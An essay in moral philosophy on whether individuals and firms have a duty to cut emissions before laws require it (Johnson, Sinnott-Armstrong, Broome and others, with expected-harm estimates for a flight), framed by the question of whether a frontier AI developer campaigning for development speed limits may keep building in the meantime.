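# Individual Climate Duties, Flying Climate Advocates and the Conduct of AI Developers

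## The argument that AI developers might borrow from climate ethics

Climate ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that studies what people, companies and states owe one another over climate change. Philosophers have long disagreed over whether a person has any duty to emit less before the law requires it. The dispute arises because warming comes from the emissions of billions of people over many decades, and no one person's share determines how much of it there will be.

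A climate scientist who flies to a conference to argue for limits on carbon emissions is an awkward test case for individual climate duties. The flight emits carbon dioxide, and the scientist understands the effects better than most people. The usual defence is that one passenger makes no difference to the climate but a law might, and conferences are among the places where people argue for one.

An AI company can be in a similar position. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would include speed limits on AI development. Meanwhile, Anthropic was working on its next model, which a six-week delay had pushed back to January, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The fear behind the proposal is that AI systems are starting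 to help build their own successors, and that this could make AI advance faster than anyone can learn to understand and control it. In the earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

A company in this position could use the scientist's defence almost unchanged. It could argue that one developer holding back will not slow AI down but a law might, so it should press for the law and keep building until it comes. But the company and the scientist differ greatly in size. Anthropic is a frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. The climate debate also includes major producers, companies whose output of coal, oil or gas is a measurable share of the world total. A frontier developer that uses the scientist's defence assumes that its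 relation to AI is roughly like a passenger's relation to the climate, not a major producer's.

### Why each party carries on

In a collective action problem, each party does better by carrying on, though all would do better if all held back. The best-known example, from Garrett Hardin's *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), is a pasture open to every herder in a district. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the milk and meat, while all the herders share the wear on the grass. Hardin's essay opens with a different case, the nuclear arms race, in which each side keeps gaining military power and losing security.

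*Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, by the philosopher Baylor Johnson (2003), quantifies the herder's incentives. On a pasture with X animals, a herder who adds one gains 1 and loses 1/X, because the herder bears only a small share of the damage. A herder who removes one loses 1 and gains 1/X. On a pasture with a hundred animals, herders who remove one therefore lose a hundred times what they gain.

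Emitters can be in the same position. Suppose there are ten of them, and any one that emits gains 3 units but makes each of the ten, itself included, lose 1 unit. The payoffs to any one of them, which we can call the tenth, are as follows.

| How many of the other nine emit | Tenth emitter's payoff from emitting | Tenth emitter's payoff from holding back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −3 |
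| 6 | −4 | −6 |
| 9 | −7 | −9 |

In every row the tenth emitter is 2 units better off emitting. The same is true of the other nine, but if all ten emit, they end up in the bottom row with −7 each, when they could have had 0 each by all holding back. This trap exists whenever the private gain (here 3) is larger than the emitter's own share of the damage (1) and smaller than the damage to everyone together (10). With only two parties, it is the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied that label to AI companies, which might all be safer if they all slowed down, although any company that slows alone risks defeat.

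In this table, an emitter who holds back loses 2 units on balance, but each of the other nine gains 1, so holding back does some good. The table explains why a self-interested party carries on emitting, but the claim that restraint would change nothing needs separate support.

Johnson supports the argument in two ways. The first is that no single herder uses enough of the pasture to harm it, and only the herders' total use does. The second is that grass spared by a careful herder will probably feed someone else's sheep. Johnson grants that this second point does not fully carry over to carbon, since one person's cut in emissions gives nobody else an incentive to emit more. An AI company would probably still rely on it, because the customers it turns away can go to a rival.

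### Holding back alone and keeping a shared rule

Unilateral restraint means holding back alone, without a rule or agreement that makes others do the same. Many people think morality requires it. According to what Johnson calls the standard answer, each of us should use only as much of a shared resource as everyone could use sustainably, whatever others do. Johnson thinks this answer confuses cutting one's own use in isolation with doing one's part in a scheme that others also follow.

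Individual restraint can achieve less than a shared rule. In the pasture model, herders can communicate only by grazing more or fewer animals. Real herders can also talk, bargain, pass laws and punish cheats, which is how real communities often escape the tragedy. A herder who responds to overgrazing only by trimming the herd gives up those other means and accepts the limit that makes the model end badly. A shared rule changes the payoffs. In the table above, a fine of more than 2 units for emitting would make holding back the better choice in every row, and each party could then expect the others to hold back too.

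Johnson holds that once such a rule exists, breaking it is free riding, which means enjoying the benefit of other people's sacrifices while avoiding one's own. This is wrong even when the rule is burdensome to keep and nobody would notice the breach. But Johnson also holds that "the obligation does not predate the agreement". Before there is a rule, cutting back alone is a sacrifice that cannot be expected to achieve its purpose, and in Johnson's view nobody has a duty to make such a sacrifice.

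One objection is that this argument proves too much. Johnson considers a crowd whose members each throw one pebble onto a pile that is slowly crushing an innocent person. No single pebble does any harm, and nobody can save the victim by abstaining, yet throwing one seems plainly wrong. Johnson's reply depends partly on what a person would sacrifice by abstaining. Someone who would sacrifice nothing has no excuse, and neither does someone who throws out of greed for a reward, but someone whom a dictator will jail for refusing has some claim to leniency. But the reply depends mainly on agreement. People already share a rule against contributing to an innocent person's death, and they have no comparable rule about using the atmosphere. A critic can ask why the existing rule does not already cover emissions that contribute to deaths. Johnson's explanation is that commons problems arise when changing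 conditions make once harmless conduct dangerous, and agreement that it is now forbidden may take a long time to form.

A company can also take a position between cutting back alone and following a shared rule by promising to slow down if its rivals do. Anthropic has said, in a statement quoted by the law and national security publication Lawfare, that it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is an offer to join a scheme rather than unilateral restraint, because Anthropic would not have to slow down until the others did.

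Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a plan that works in the opposite order. One company first stops its capability research, moves the staff to safety work and products, and resumes training if the pause does not lead others to pause. The restraint starts out unilateral but is meant to become common. Johnson's objection to lone cuts applies less well to this plan, because it assumes that users can signal only through their use. Johnson notes that this assumption is realistic when there are very many users and they have poor means of communication. Neither condition holds for frontier AI companies.

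### The four premises

The defence that a frontier developer might borrow can be set out like this:

1. One party's restraint would not change the outcome.
2. Only rules that bind everyone would change it.
3. So the party's duty is to work for such rules.
4. So carrying on in the meantime is neither wrong nor hypocritical.

Strictly, (3) and (4) are conclusions, but it is convenient to call all four premises because people can reject any one of them separately.

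Johnson defends (1) to (3) for ordinary users of a commons, along with the claim in (4) that carrying on is not wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong's *It's Not My Fault* (2005) later reached a similar conclusion about personal emissions by a different argument. Corey Katz comes closest to discussing the flying scientist's case, in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog. Katz argues that the main duty of people whose emissions serve luxuries is to work for new laws and persuade others to accept them. Cutting their own emissions may be part of that work, but Katz concludes that "you shouldn't feel guilty for driving to the Sierra Club meetings", referring to a large American environmental organisation.

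The step from (2) to (3) needs a further assumption, since people aren't obliged to seek rules merely because only rules would help. Johnson derives the obligation from a general duty to promote the common good, which is what Kant called an imperfect duty, one that requires no fixed amount of time or effort. Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, accepts this and adds a second source. On Kahn's view, anyone who would otherwise contribute to such a harm must take reasonable precautions, which in these cases means trying to establish a collective solution. This gives contributors, but not bystanders, a second reason to seek rules, which matters if the contributor is an AI company.

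There is also some tension between (1) and (3). In *On individual and shared obligations*, Gunnar Björnsson calls the idea behind (1) "individual incapability": with few exceptions, nothing one person does can significantly affect whether a problem like climate change gets resolved. It can then seem that the importance of the problem gives no individual a duty to act towards solving it. Björnsson rejects that inference. The inference threatens the duty to campaign as much as the duty to cut emissions, because one campaigner seldom decides whether a law passes.

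Johnson answers that organising avoids the worst features of the commons. A rival's herd can eat the grass that one herder spares, but nobody can take the benefits of someone else's organising in the same way, and an organiser can use any means of persuasion. This is a reason to expect more from organising in general, but it doesn't show how much one organiser adds.

The step from (3) to (4) also has a gap, because a duty to work for rules does not rule out a second duty to hold back in the meantime. Johnson closes the gap by claiming that the only reason for unilateral restraint is to avert the tragedy, so there is no reason for restraint that cannot avert it. If there are other reasons, such as the unfairness of continuing to take more than one's share, carrying on could be wrong even if (1), (2) and (3) are true.

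Premise (1) depends entirely on the size of the party. It is a causal claim about what would happen if this party held back, and it may be true of a passenger and false of a company. Johnson allows for this, saying that the argument is not meant for a user whose use alone is enough to damage the commons. Björnsson's principle is likewise about individual human agents. Premise (2) also depends on size, though less directly. If a handful of parties account for most of the activity, an agreement among them might achieve much of what a rule binding everyone would. Premise (3) and the claim in (4) that carrying on is not wrong both rest on these causal claims, so neither is more secure than they are.

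Johnson extends the conclusion to companies, but on somewhat different grounds. Johnson argues that we cannot expect firms to take on costly environmental plans voluntarily, because doing so would put them at a competitive disadvantage that might only threaten their survival. This argument is mainly about how restraint would hurt the firm. A company could face too much competition to hold back comfortably and still be large enough for its restraint to matter.

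The charge of hypocrisy in (4) concerns honesty and integrity, so it depends on what the party says about itself and others. A scientist who tells other people that they ought to stop flying contradicts that message by boarding a plane, but one who only wants governments to tax aviation does not. Likewise, a company can ask for a limit on all developers, including itself, and exceed that limit before it becomes law without contradicting anything it has said. The charge would be stronger if the company had declared that no responsible company would train a model above the limit.

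The request also has to be sincere. Alex Bores, a New York legislator quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, complained of a "long history" of technology companies saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Johnson excuses firms for not acting alone and condemns only those that actively oppose collective agreements. Sincerity does not depend on an actor's size, since a very large company can be candid about the harm it does and a passenger can be hypocritical about a flight that changes nothing.

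The causal question and the question of honesty are connected when a party makes claims about its own influence. Amodei writes that how dangerous AI is will largely depend on its builders and the societies that govern it, and that being the leading company "also accelerates the field". A developer that says such things will find it hard to also invoke premise (1), whatever the causal facts are. It would have to maintain that the way it builds AI changes the risk, but that unilaterally building less, or more slowly, would not.

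## Why some philosophers say one person's emissions do no wrong

According to the no-difference argument, a person has no duty to cut their emissions, because the cut would not change how much harm anyone suffers. Johnson based one version on the structure of a commons. Sinnott-Armstrong reached another after searching for a moral principle that would condemn a single drive and finding none. Both still think people have a duty to address climate change politically.

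### Restraint that cannot achieve its purpose

Johnson thinks nobody has a duty to cut back alone, because one user takes too little to damage a commons and cannot expect to save it. A murderer might argue similarly that one murderer's restraint will not stop other people from killing. Johnson replies that every murder has its own victim, whom restraint would save. A harder case is a poisoner who kills someone with many small doses, none of them harmful alone. As in the commons, only the total does harm, but the poisoner controls the total and can prevent the death by stopping, so the smallness of each dose is no excuse. A commons user is excused because all of that user's acts together make up only a small part of the total.

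The argument is weaker when restraint requires little sacrifice. Johnson compares restraint to a bet that enough other people will also hold back. The bet is more reasonable when restraint is easy, because each person has less to lose and more people will join in. Johnson says that users of a commons typically have a lot to lose. A herder who would lose a livelihood has a good reason not to bet, but someone who burns fuel for amusement does not, so Johnson's argument is a much better defence of the herder.

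Johnson accepts that cutting one's own emissions may encourage people to persevere with political work and help convince others that a campaigner is sincere. It can also be a form of what Johnson calls pioneering. People who have lived without cars, for example, may know best where public transport is missing. Johnson says such cuts may be praiseworthy, as long as they do not severely deprive anyone or replace organising.

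### A Sunday drive for fun

Sinnott-Armstrong considers the kind of case that Johnson's argument covers least well, in which someone drives a fuel-hungry SUV on a Sunday afternoon just for fun. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) call this joyguzzling in *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, and it has become the standard test case in the debate. The driver has no need to make the trip, so if this drive breaks no obligation, few ordinary emissions do.

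Spigt (2019), in *Individual Responsibility for Anthropogenic Global Climate Change*, sets out Sinnott-Armstrong's 2005 argument as three premises: individuals do not always inherit the obligations of the groups they belong to, a single drive is not enough to harm anyone, and no general moral principle forbids it. Sinnott-Armstrong supports the first premise with the example of a dangerous bridge that the government ought to repair. If the government fails to, no individual has to repair the bridge instead, or even fill in one crack, although the bridge would be safe if everyone filled in one. Individuals ought to press the government to act.

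So an obligation not to take the drive would have to come from a principle that applies directly to individuals. Sinnott-Armstrong considers about a dozen candidates.

#### Harm, contribution and risk

The most obvious reason to think the drive is wrong is the harm principle, which forbids acts that harm other people. Sinnott-Armstrong answers that the drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for climate change. Climate change will happen even if the driver stays at home, and it would not happen if he were the only one driving.

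An act can cause harm without being necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose five people are pushing a car with someone inside off a cliff, three would be enough, and a sixth joins in. Sinnott-Armstrong agrees that the sixth person helps to cause the death, but only because that person intends harm and is doing something unusual. When someone starts a fire by striking a match, we call the striking the cause, not the oxygen, because oxygen is normally there. Sunday drives are also normal, and the drivers do not intend to warm the planet, so neither reason applies to them.

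Vance (2025), in *Against Sinnott-Armstrong*, tests this explanation by removing the intention to harm. The people pushing the car now want only light exercise, although they foresee that someone will die. A passing jogger, who correctly sees that another person pushing will make no difference, joins in for the exercise. The jogger clearly acts wrongly, so intending harm cannot be what makes pushing wrong. Sinnott-Armstrong could still say that the act is wrong because it is unusual, but joining in would be no less wrong if pushing occupied cars off cliffs became a popular form of exercise.

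The contribution principle forbids making a problem worse, which seems easier to apply to a drive. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that climate change is worse only if more people or animals suffer, or suffer more, and that one drive has neither effect. He compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already flooding a town downstream. Pouring in cyanide would be different, because a particular person might later drink some of it, whereas greenhouse gases are harmless in small quantities. Vance likens adding the carbon dioxide from one gallon of fuel to the atmosphere with adding one drop to a flood a metre deep that covers more than 40 times the area of Vatican City.

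An indirect harm principle would forbid acts that lead other people to do harm, such as setting them a bad example. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks one driver has far too little influence for this to matter. A principle against emitting any greenhouse gas would forbid the drive, but it would also forbid exercise, which makes people breathe out more carbon dioxide.

A principle against putting others at risk looks more promising, because it explains why drunk driving is wrong even when nobody gets hurt. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that we can identify the victim when a drunk driver hurts someone, but nobody can identify a victim of the Sunday drive. This reply is incomplete, because there can be a victim nobody can identify. The philosopher John Broome argues that the drive creates an expectation of harm, whoever the victims turn out to be.

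#### Intention and character

Other principles concern the driver's state of mind. Immanuel Kant held that people should act only on maxims, or personal policies, that they could will everyone to follow. Sinnott-Armstrong replies that the driver's maxim is to have fun, and that emitting gases is not part of the aim. Skjerve and Lavik (2019) are not convinced that this shows the maxim can be universalised. The result depends heavily on how one describes the maxim, because it is easier to will everyone to have fun than to will everyone to have fun in ways that together cause severe harm.

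A related principle comes from the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm that people intend from harm they merely foresee. The version that Sinnott-Armstrong considers forbids harming anyone intentionally, whether as an end or as a means. The driver does not intend to harm anyone, so this principle does not apply.

The virtue principle forbids acts that express a vice. Sinnott-Armstrong asks why driving for fun should count as a vice if it harms no one. The world might well be better if more people had green virtues such as moderation and love of nature, but in his view this does not oblige anyone to stay at home.

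#### Laws, groups and what everyone does

Sinnott-Armstrong rejects the view that it is wrong to do what ought to be illegal. Even if the government ought to raise the fuel tax, it does not follow that drivers should already be paying the extra money. Similarly, a driver might have a duty to campaign for a ban on gas guzzlers without having a duty to give one up before the ban.

The group principle forbids acts that make a person a member of a group whose acts together cause harm. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks that this assumes what it needs to prove, and offers a counterexample in which everyone in an airport is talking so loudly that some passengers cannot hear the announcements and miss their flights. It does not seem immoral for one more person to talk at the same volume, since the harm will happen anyway. In another example, the government sends everyone a cheque for $600. If everyone cashes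 their cheque, programmes for the poor will suffer, but one person who tears up a cheque will not save them.

Vance raises the stakes in the airport example. One passenger is carrying a kidney for a transplant, and the patient will die if the courier misses a gate change. Airport staff have handed out leaflets warning that the noise is likely to cause harm. It now seems wrong to add to the noise, even though one voice makes no difference. If so, people tolerate ordinary airport noise because it rarely does serious harm, which is not true of greenhouse gas emissions.

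The general action principle forbids an act if it would be worse for everyone to do the same. Sinnott-Armstrong rejects it because it would be disastrous if nobody had children, yet a person who decides not to have any does nothing wrong. He also rejects a version that forbids an act if it would be worse for everyone to be permitted to do it. A contractualist principle forbids breaking any rule that nobody could reasonably reject as a public rule for society. He thinks this principle also fails to establish an obligation.

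#### What the survey can establish

The replies to the contribution and virtue principles, like the original airport example, assume that an act does no harm if it makes no difference to anyone's welfare. If the drive does harm someone, several of the replies fail at once.

A survey also cannot rule out a principle that nobody has thought of yet. The 2005 paper's abstract nevertheless concludes that "there is no defensible moral principle" showing that individuals must reduce their emissions. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude more cautiously that nobody has yet proposed a good reason to think that joyguzzling violates a moral requirement.

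### What the driver still ought to do

Sinnott-Armstrong denies only that the driver breaks an obligation. He thinks staying at home may still be morally better, people who save fuel may deserve praise, and publicly condemning wasteful driving in general may be justified. He also allows that people who regularly drive wastefully should perhaps feel guilty, and that parents should perhaps teach their children to feel this way.

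That last concession is awkward, because people normally feel guilty about doing something they were obliged not to do. Sinnott-Armstrong could reply that guilt is a useful habit that makes people behave better, whether or not they have broken an obligation. But then a driver who felt guilty would be mistaken, even if the guilt was helpful.

Sinnott-Armstrong does think individuals have an obligation to get governments to do their job. They can protest, vote, support organisations that fight climate change and work for candidates who would change policy. Buying an efficient car and insulating one's home isn't enough, because reducing one's own emissions does little or nothing to stop global warming. He thinks it is better to enjoy the Sunday drive while working to make such drives illegal.

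One more campaigner rarely changes a law, so a natural defence of this political duty is that campaigning has a small chance of doing a great deal of good. Anyone who defends the duty this way treats small chances as morally important. A drive might also have a small chance of doing a great deal of harm, so they need a further reason to ignore that risk. Johnson, who compares restraint to a bet whose odds matter, faces a similar difficulty.

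### Harm that emerges only from large quantities

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong defend the narrow claim that someone who emits "reasonable amounts" of greenhouse gas purely for fun does not violate any moral requirement. Breaking a moral requirement without justification makes a person liable to blame or some other sanction, whereas failing to do something generous, such as giving to a particular charity, does not. So even if every fully virtuous person would stay at home rather than emit for fun, this would not show that anyone is required to. The claim is also limited to most people's present circumstances, since a new law, a change in social norms or a promise could create a requirement.

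They also answer the objection that members of a group can each do wrong by contributing to what the group does. For example, each senator who stabbed Julius Caesar did wrong, even if no single wound was necessary to kill him. They reply that, unlike joyguzzlers, the senators planned their act together, intended Caesar's death, and each made a separate wound.

Much of the 2018 paper concerns an argument that assigns each drive a share of the total harm. Knowt's *Notes on What’s Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, an outline of the paper, include the arithmetic:

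1. Raising the concentration of carbon dioxide by 100 parts per million within decades will cause a very large amount of suffering, S.
2. One joyguzzle raises the concentration by about one part per quintillion, or 1/10¹⁸.
3. This is 1/10¹⁴ of the larger increase, so it causes suffering of roughly S/10¹⁴.
4. That is enough suffering to make the drive wrong.

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong mainly object to step 3, which assumes that harm divides in the same way as the gas. They think climate harm is emergent, meaning that it belongs to large quantities of greenhouse gas and not to their smallest parts. Oil is slimy, but a single molecule does not cause a small part of the sliminess. They also compare a drive to the loss of one hair, writing in a line Vance quotes that "a plucked hair makes no difference to a person's baldness".

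Vance defends the idea that many acts can together cause great harm even if none of them causes any by itself. This can seem absurd, but Vance supports it with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A thousand torturers each turn a dial once, and each turn increases an electric current so slightly that the victim cannot feel the change. By the end, the victim is in severe pain. No particular turn makes the pain worse, just as losing no particular hair makes someone bald. Vance accepts that no single torturer causes any harm, but thinks that the torturers still act wrongly.

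These comparisons work best for harms without sharp boundaries. Baldness has no sharp boundary, and perhaps pain has none either, but deaths come in whole numbers. Suppose a certain quantity of emissions would kill a thousand people and zero emissions would kill nobody. If we add the emissions one drive at a time, the number of deaths must at some point rise from 0 to 1. This would be a threshold effect, in which most single acts change nothing but an occasional one causes a large change. A defender of emergence could reply that there is no definite fact about which drive raises the number, but this is harder to believe about a death than about baldness.

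### Bringing a threshold forward

Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong have a second objection in case the one from emergence fails. Suppose that a drive does push the climate over some threshold. Other people are emitting all the time, so their emissions would have crossed the same threshold a fraction of a second later anyway. The drive only brings the harm forward slightly, which Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong do not consider morally significant. Mark Budolfson, another philosopher whom Vance quotes, makes the same point about catastrophic tipping points.

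The delay is short. People emit more than a thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide every second, and burning a gallon of petrol releases about nine kilograms. Skipping a drive that uses one gallon would therefore delay the threshold by less than a hundred-thousandth of a second.

A very short delay may still matter if it affects enough people. A delay of eight millionths of a second for each of eight billion people adds up to nearly 18 hours. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong can deny that it makes sense to add up delays that nobody could notice. But this is close to claiming that tiny harms don't add up at all, which the emergence objection was supposed to show. The timing objection may therefore be less useful as a fallback than it appears.

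The timing objection also depends on emissions continuing. If the world eventually stops adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, the concentration will peak, and emissions from an earlier drive could affect whether it ever crosses a threshold, not just when. Budolfson's version allows for this by covering only thresholds that people might cross now or in the foreseeable future.

### How small an emitter has to be

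In *Against Broome’s “Against Denialism”*, Bakshi (2023) gives the name "individual denialism" to the view that people do no wrong by emitting small amounts of greenhouse gas, and lists Elizabeth Cripps and Aaron Maltais among those who have defended similar positions. Maltais writes that "obligations to reduce one's greenhouse gas emissions appear to be difficult to justify", but argues for an obligation at least to vote green. In *Climate Change and the Moral Agent*, Cripps holds that people whose separate acts predictably add up to serious harm share a duty to end it, which for each person mainly means promoting collective action. Her practical advice is therefore much the same as Johnson's, but she bases it partly on people's own role in the harm.

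All these positions concern small emitters. Bakshi notes that even individual deniers will say that someone who emits an enormous amount does wrong. Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong's phrase "reasonable amounts" sets a similar limit but does not define how much is reasonable.

Johnson's exclusion covers only users who could damage the commons by themselves, which is too narrow for the argument. An emitter that produced a tenth of the world's carbon dioxide might not damage the atmosphere alone, because oceans and forests might be able to absorb that much if nobody else emitted anything. Johnson's exclusion would then not apply. But if this emitter stopped for ten years and nobody made up the shortfall, the world would reach any given concentration of carbon dioxide about a year later. Johnson excuses ordinary users because their restraint cannot be expected to prevent the harm, or even to contribute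 to preventing it, and that reason does not excuse an emitter of this size. The argument requires that an emitter's restraint would achieve almost nothing, whether or not its emissions could do damage by themselves.

The limit must also apply to all of an emitter's acts together, not to each one separately. A large emitter burns its fuel litre by litre, and no single litre matters more than a Sunday drive. If the smallness of each act were a sufficient excuse, the largest emitter in the world would be innocent. Johnson's poisoner has no such excuse, because the poisoner controls all the doses.

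Emergence makes it difficult to say exactly where the exemption ends. If no single drive turns a harmless quantity of emissions into a harmful one, then no single drive turns a small emitter into an enormous one either. There can still be clear cases at both ends, as there are with baldness. The Sunday driver is clearly a small emitter, but an intermediate emitter cannot assume that the argument covers it. Similarly, a frontier developer using this defense would have to show that little would change if it stopped all its frontier work, not just that one more training run makes little difference.

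## Whether one flight does harm in expectation

The expected harm of an act is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. If an act could have n outcomes, and outcome i has probability pᵢ and does harm hᵢ, then:

Expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ

Benefits count as negative harms. An act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten people, and no other effects, has an expected harm of 0.00001 deaths, even if nobody dies. A traveller choosing between flying and staying at home would compare the expected harm of each.

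Sinnott-Armstrong and Kingston focus mostly on the actual effects of a single drive. John Broome replies that nobody can know these effects when deciding whether to drive, so the decision should depend on expected harm. If Broome is right, a traveller cannot excuse a flight just by saying that it will probably make no difference.

### From unpredictable weather to expected harm

Broome, in *Against Denialism*, a paper from 2019, considers a Sunday drive that emits 25 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The argument applies equally to a flight:

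1. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small disturbance now can lead to completely different weather later.
2. The drive disturbs the atmosphere, so it will change which people later storms and diseases strike.
3. Nobody can know whether these changes will do more harm or more good.
4. When people cannot know the results of an act, they should judge it by its expected value.
5. Adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere does harm in expectation, and the social cost of carbon measures how much.
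6. So the drive does expected harm, even if it turns out to do good.

Meteorologists do not know whether the flap of a butterfly's wings can affect the weather globally, because the viscosity of the air may damp out the disturbance first. But viscosity matters only at scales below a centimetre, and a car disturbs far more air than that. Broome therefore expects the drive to make the world's weather entirely different in a few decades. He expects typhoons to form in different places and cholera to break out among different people, so the drive will cause some deaths and prevent others. He sees "literally zero probability" that it will do neither harm nor good.

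None of this yet counts against driving. Broome thinks the drive is about as likely to do good as harm, and staying at home would also affect the weather. The argument needs step 5, which concerns the climate, the average of the weather over long periods. The climate is much more predictable than the weather on any one day. More carbon dioxide makes dangerous weather more common on average, so the drive is very slightly more likely to do harm than good.

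A slight difference in probability can matter when the stakes are high. Suppose an act has a 50.0001% chance of causing one extra death and a 49.9999% chance of preventing one. Its expected harm is 0.000002 deaths. Nobody could detect the difference by looking at one such act, but a million of them would on average cause two more deaths than they prevented.

The conclusion does not depend on the atmosphere being this sensitive. Cullity (2019), in *Climate harms*, rules out the possibility that harm rises smoothly, with each emission doing a tiny amount, because deaths come in whole numbers. Harm might instead rise in steps, so that most emissions do nothing and a few trigger an extra storm or epidemic, or it might jump up and down chaotically. Scientists do not know which of these is right, or whether the truth is a mixture, but Cullity argues that it makes no moral difference because emissions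 do expected harm in both cases. Someone who dumps toxic waste near a town acts recklessly even if the waste will probably never reach the water supply.

### How much harm one person does

The philosopher John Nolt published the best-known estimate in 2011. Nolt estimated that an average American is responsible for about one two-billionth of the climate change that greenhouse gas emissions up to 2040 will cause, and that about 100 billion people will live during the next thousand years. If climate change seriously harms or kills four billion of them, or 4%, the average American's share is two people.

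Nolt worked out the American's share carefully but did not justify the 4%, which was meant as an illustration. Philosophers and journalists have often quoted the result as an estimate anyway. Cullity tries to give it a better basis by starting from published estimates of deaths from climate change, which were 150,000 for the year 2000 and 300,000 for 2010. Assuming that deaths keep rising at the same rate per degree, Cullity gets 540,000 a year at 1.8°C of warming, or 540 million over a thousand years. The American's share of this, one two-billionth, is about a quarter of a death. The same method gives 290 cases in which someone needs emergency help or suffers serious damage to their livelihood.

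Cullity regards these figures as a lower bound, partly because the published estimates leave out many kinds of harm. But the calculation extends a line through only two points and assumes that people will keep dying at the same rate for a thousand years. Cullity ignores the possibility that later generations will remove the gas, on the grounds that someone who creates a threat cannot take credit for other people's efforts to avert it. That may be a fair way to assess blame, but it makes the result a poor prediction of how many people will die.

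Broome's later estimate counts years of life. It appears in *How Much Harm Does Each of Us Do?*, a paper in Roussos and Bowman's *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations* (2021). Broome started from a study by the economist Tamma Carleton and colleagues, who divided the world's land into 24,378 areas and used records from 38% of them to relate death rates to temperature. They published the results only in dollars, so Broome had to work backwards. For a future in which the world responds moderately strongly to climate change, the steps are as follows:

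1. One tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 does $18.90 of harm related to deaths. About 14% of this is money that people spend on adapting to heat, which leaves $16.30 for the loss of life itself.
2. The study uses an American value of $10.95 million for a life. An American of median age has about 42.2 years left, so each year is worth about $259,000. Adjusting from average American income to average world income reduces this to $74,300.
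3. Dividing $16.30 by $74,300 gives 0.000219 years of life per tonne, or just under two hours.
4. An average American emits about 1,200 tonnes in a lifetime, which makes 0.263 years.
5. The study in effect gives less weight to years of life the later people lose them, by 0.5% a year. Broome sees no good reason for this and guesses that removing the discount would roughly double the total, to about half a year.

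If the world responds weakly, the harm per tonne starts at $98.90, and the same method gives a loss of 1.34 years of life before correcting for discounting. The discount rate is also higher, at 1.15% a year. Broome guesses that discounting removes 75% to 80% of the loss from the figure, so an average American's emissions would shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total.

The half-year figure is more reliable because Broome's guess about discounting only doubles it, whereas in the other case the guess accounts for most of the six or seven years. Broome also treats the weak response, with almost 5°C of warming, as a worst-case baseline and not a prediction. Both figures leave out harms other than death, harm to animals, and the possibility of a catastrophe, which Broome had no way to estimate.

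All these calculations assign one emitter a share of a much larger harm. Kawall (2011), in *Future Harms and Current Offspring*, objects to this step in Nolt's calculation. Suppose an evil genius makes you choose between giving one person a lethal dose of poison and dividing the same dose among two billion people. Dividing it is clearly better because it would harm almost nobody, but arithmetic like Nolt's seems to make the two options equivalent.

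Kawall acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because billions of other people are also emitting. This difference is decisive. Suppose other poisoners have already given each of the two billion people a random amount of poison between nothing and a full lethal dose. Adding another two-billionth of a lethal dose then gives each person a one-in-two-billion chance of reaching a lethal dose. Across two billion people, that adds up to one expected death, the result that seemed absurd.

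### A return flight in numbers

Nye writes in *Why Should We Try to Be Sustainable?* that a return flight across a continent can emit a tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent per passenger. Carbon dioxide equivalent expresses other greenhouse gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with a similar warming effect. Longer flights emit more, but a tonne is a convenient figure.

The social cost of carbon is an estimate in money of the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Economists calculate it by modelling the future with and without some extra emissions and valuing the difference. Kevin Rennert and colleagues estimated it at $185 in a 2022 *Nature* study. On this estimate, the flight does $185 of expected harm. The following table compares this with the estimates in years of life. It uses the lower end of Nolt's estimate, which Nye puts at one life of 80 years for every 1,840 tonnes.

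| Estimate | Lifetime emissions | Expected harm over a lifetime | Expected harm of a one-tonne flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolt, lower end | 1,840 tonnes | 80 years of life | 16 days of life |
| Broome, weak response | 1,200 tonnes | 6 to 7 years of life | about 2 days of life |
| Broome, moderately strong response | 1,200 tonnes | half a year of life | just under 4 hours of life |
| Social cost of carbon at $185 | 1,200 tonnes | $222,000 | $185 |

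The harm measured in money overlaps with the harm measured in years of life, because the social cost of carbon includes deaths. That cost also depends heavily on how economists value those deaths. When the economist Daniel Bressler added deaths to a standard model in 2021, its estimate rose from $37 a tonne to $258. Bressler (2025), in *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, finds that the choice that now matters most is how to value lives in poorer countries compared with richer ones. Many estimates value a life by how much people would pay to reduce their risk of dying. Broome (2024), in *Writings on Climate Change*, criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency for doing this without adjusting for income. Poor people would pay less because they have less money, which doesn't mean their lives matter less.

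The differences between the figures in the table affect how serious the harm sounds. Hiller's *A “Famine, Affluence, and Morality” for Climate Change?* uses Nolt's figure to calculate that a 25-mile Sunday drive does about six person-hours of expected harm, the equivalent of ruining someone's afternoon. On Broome's half-year figure, the same drive would take only about three minutes of life, which is far less than an afternoon but may still be too much to take from somebody for fun.

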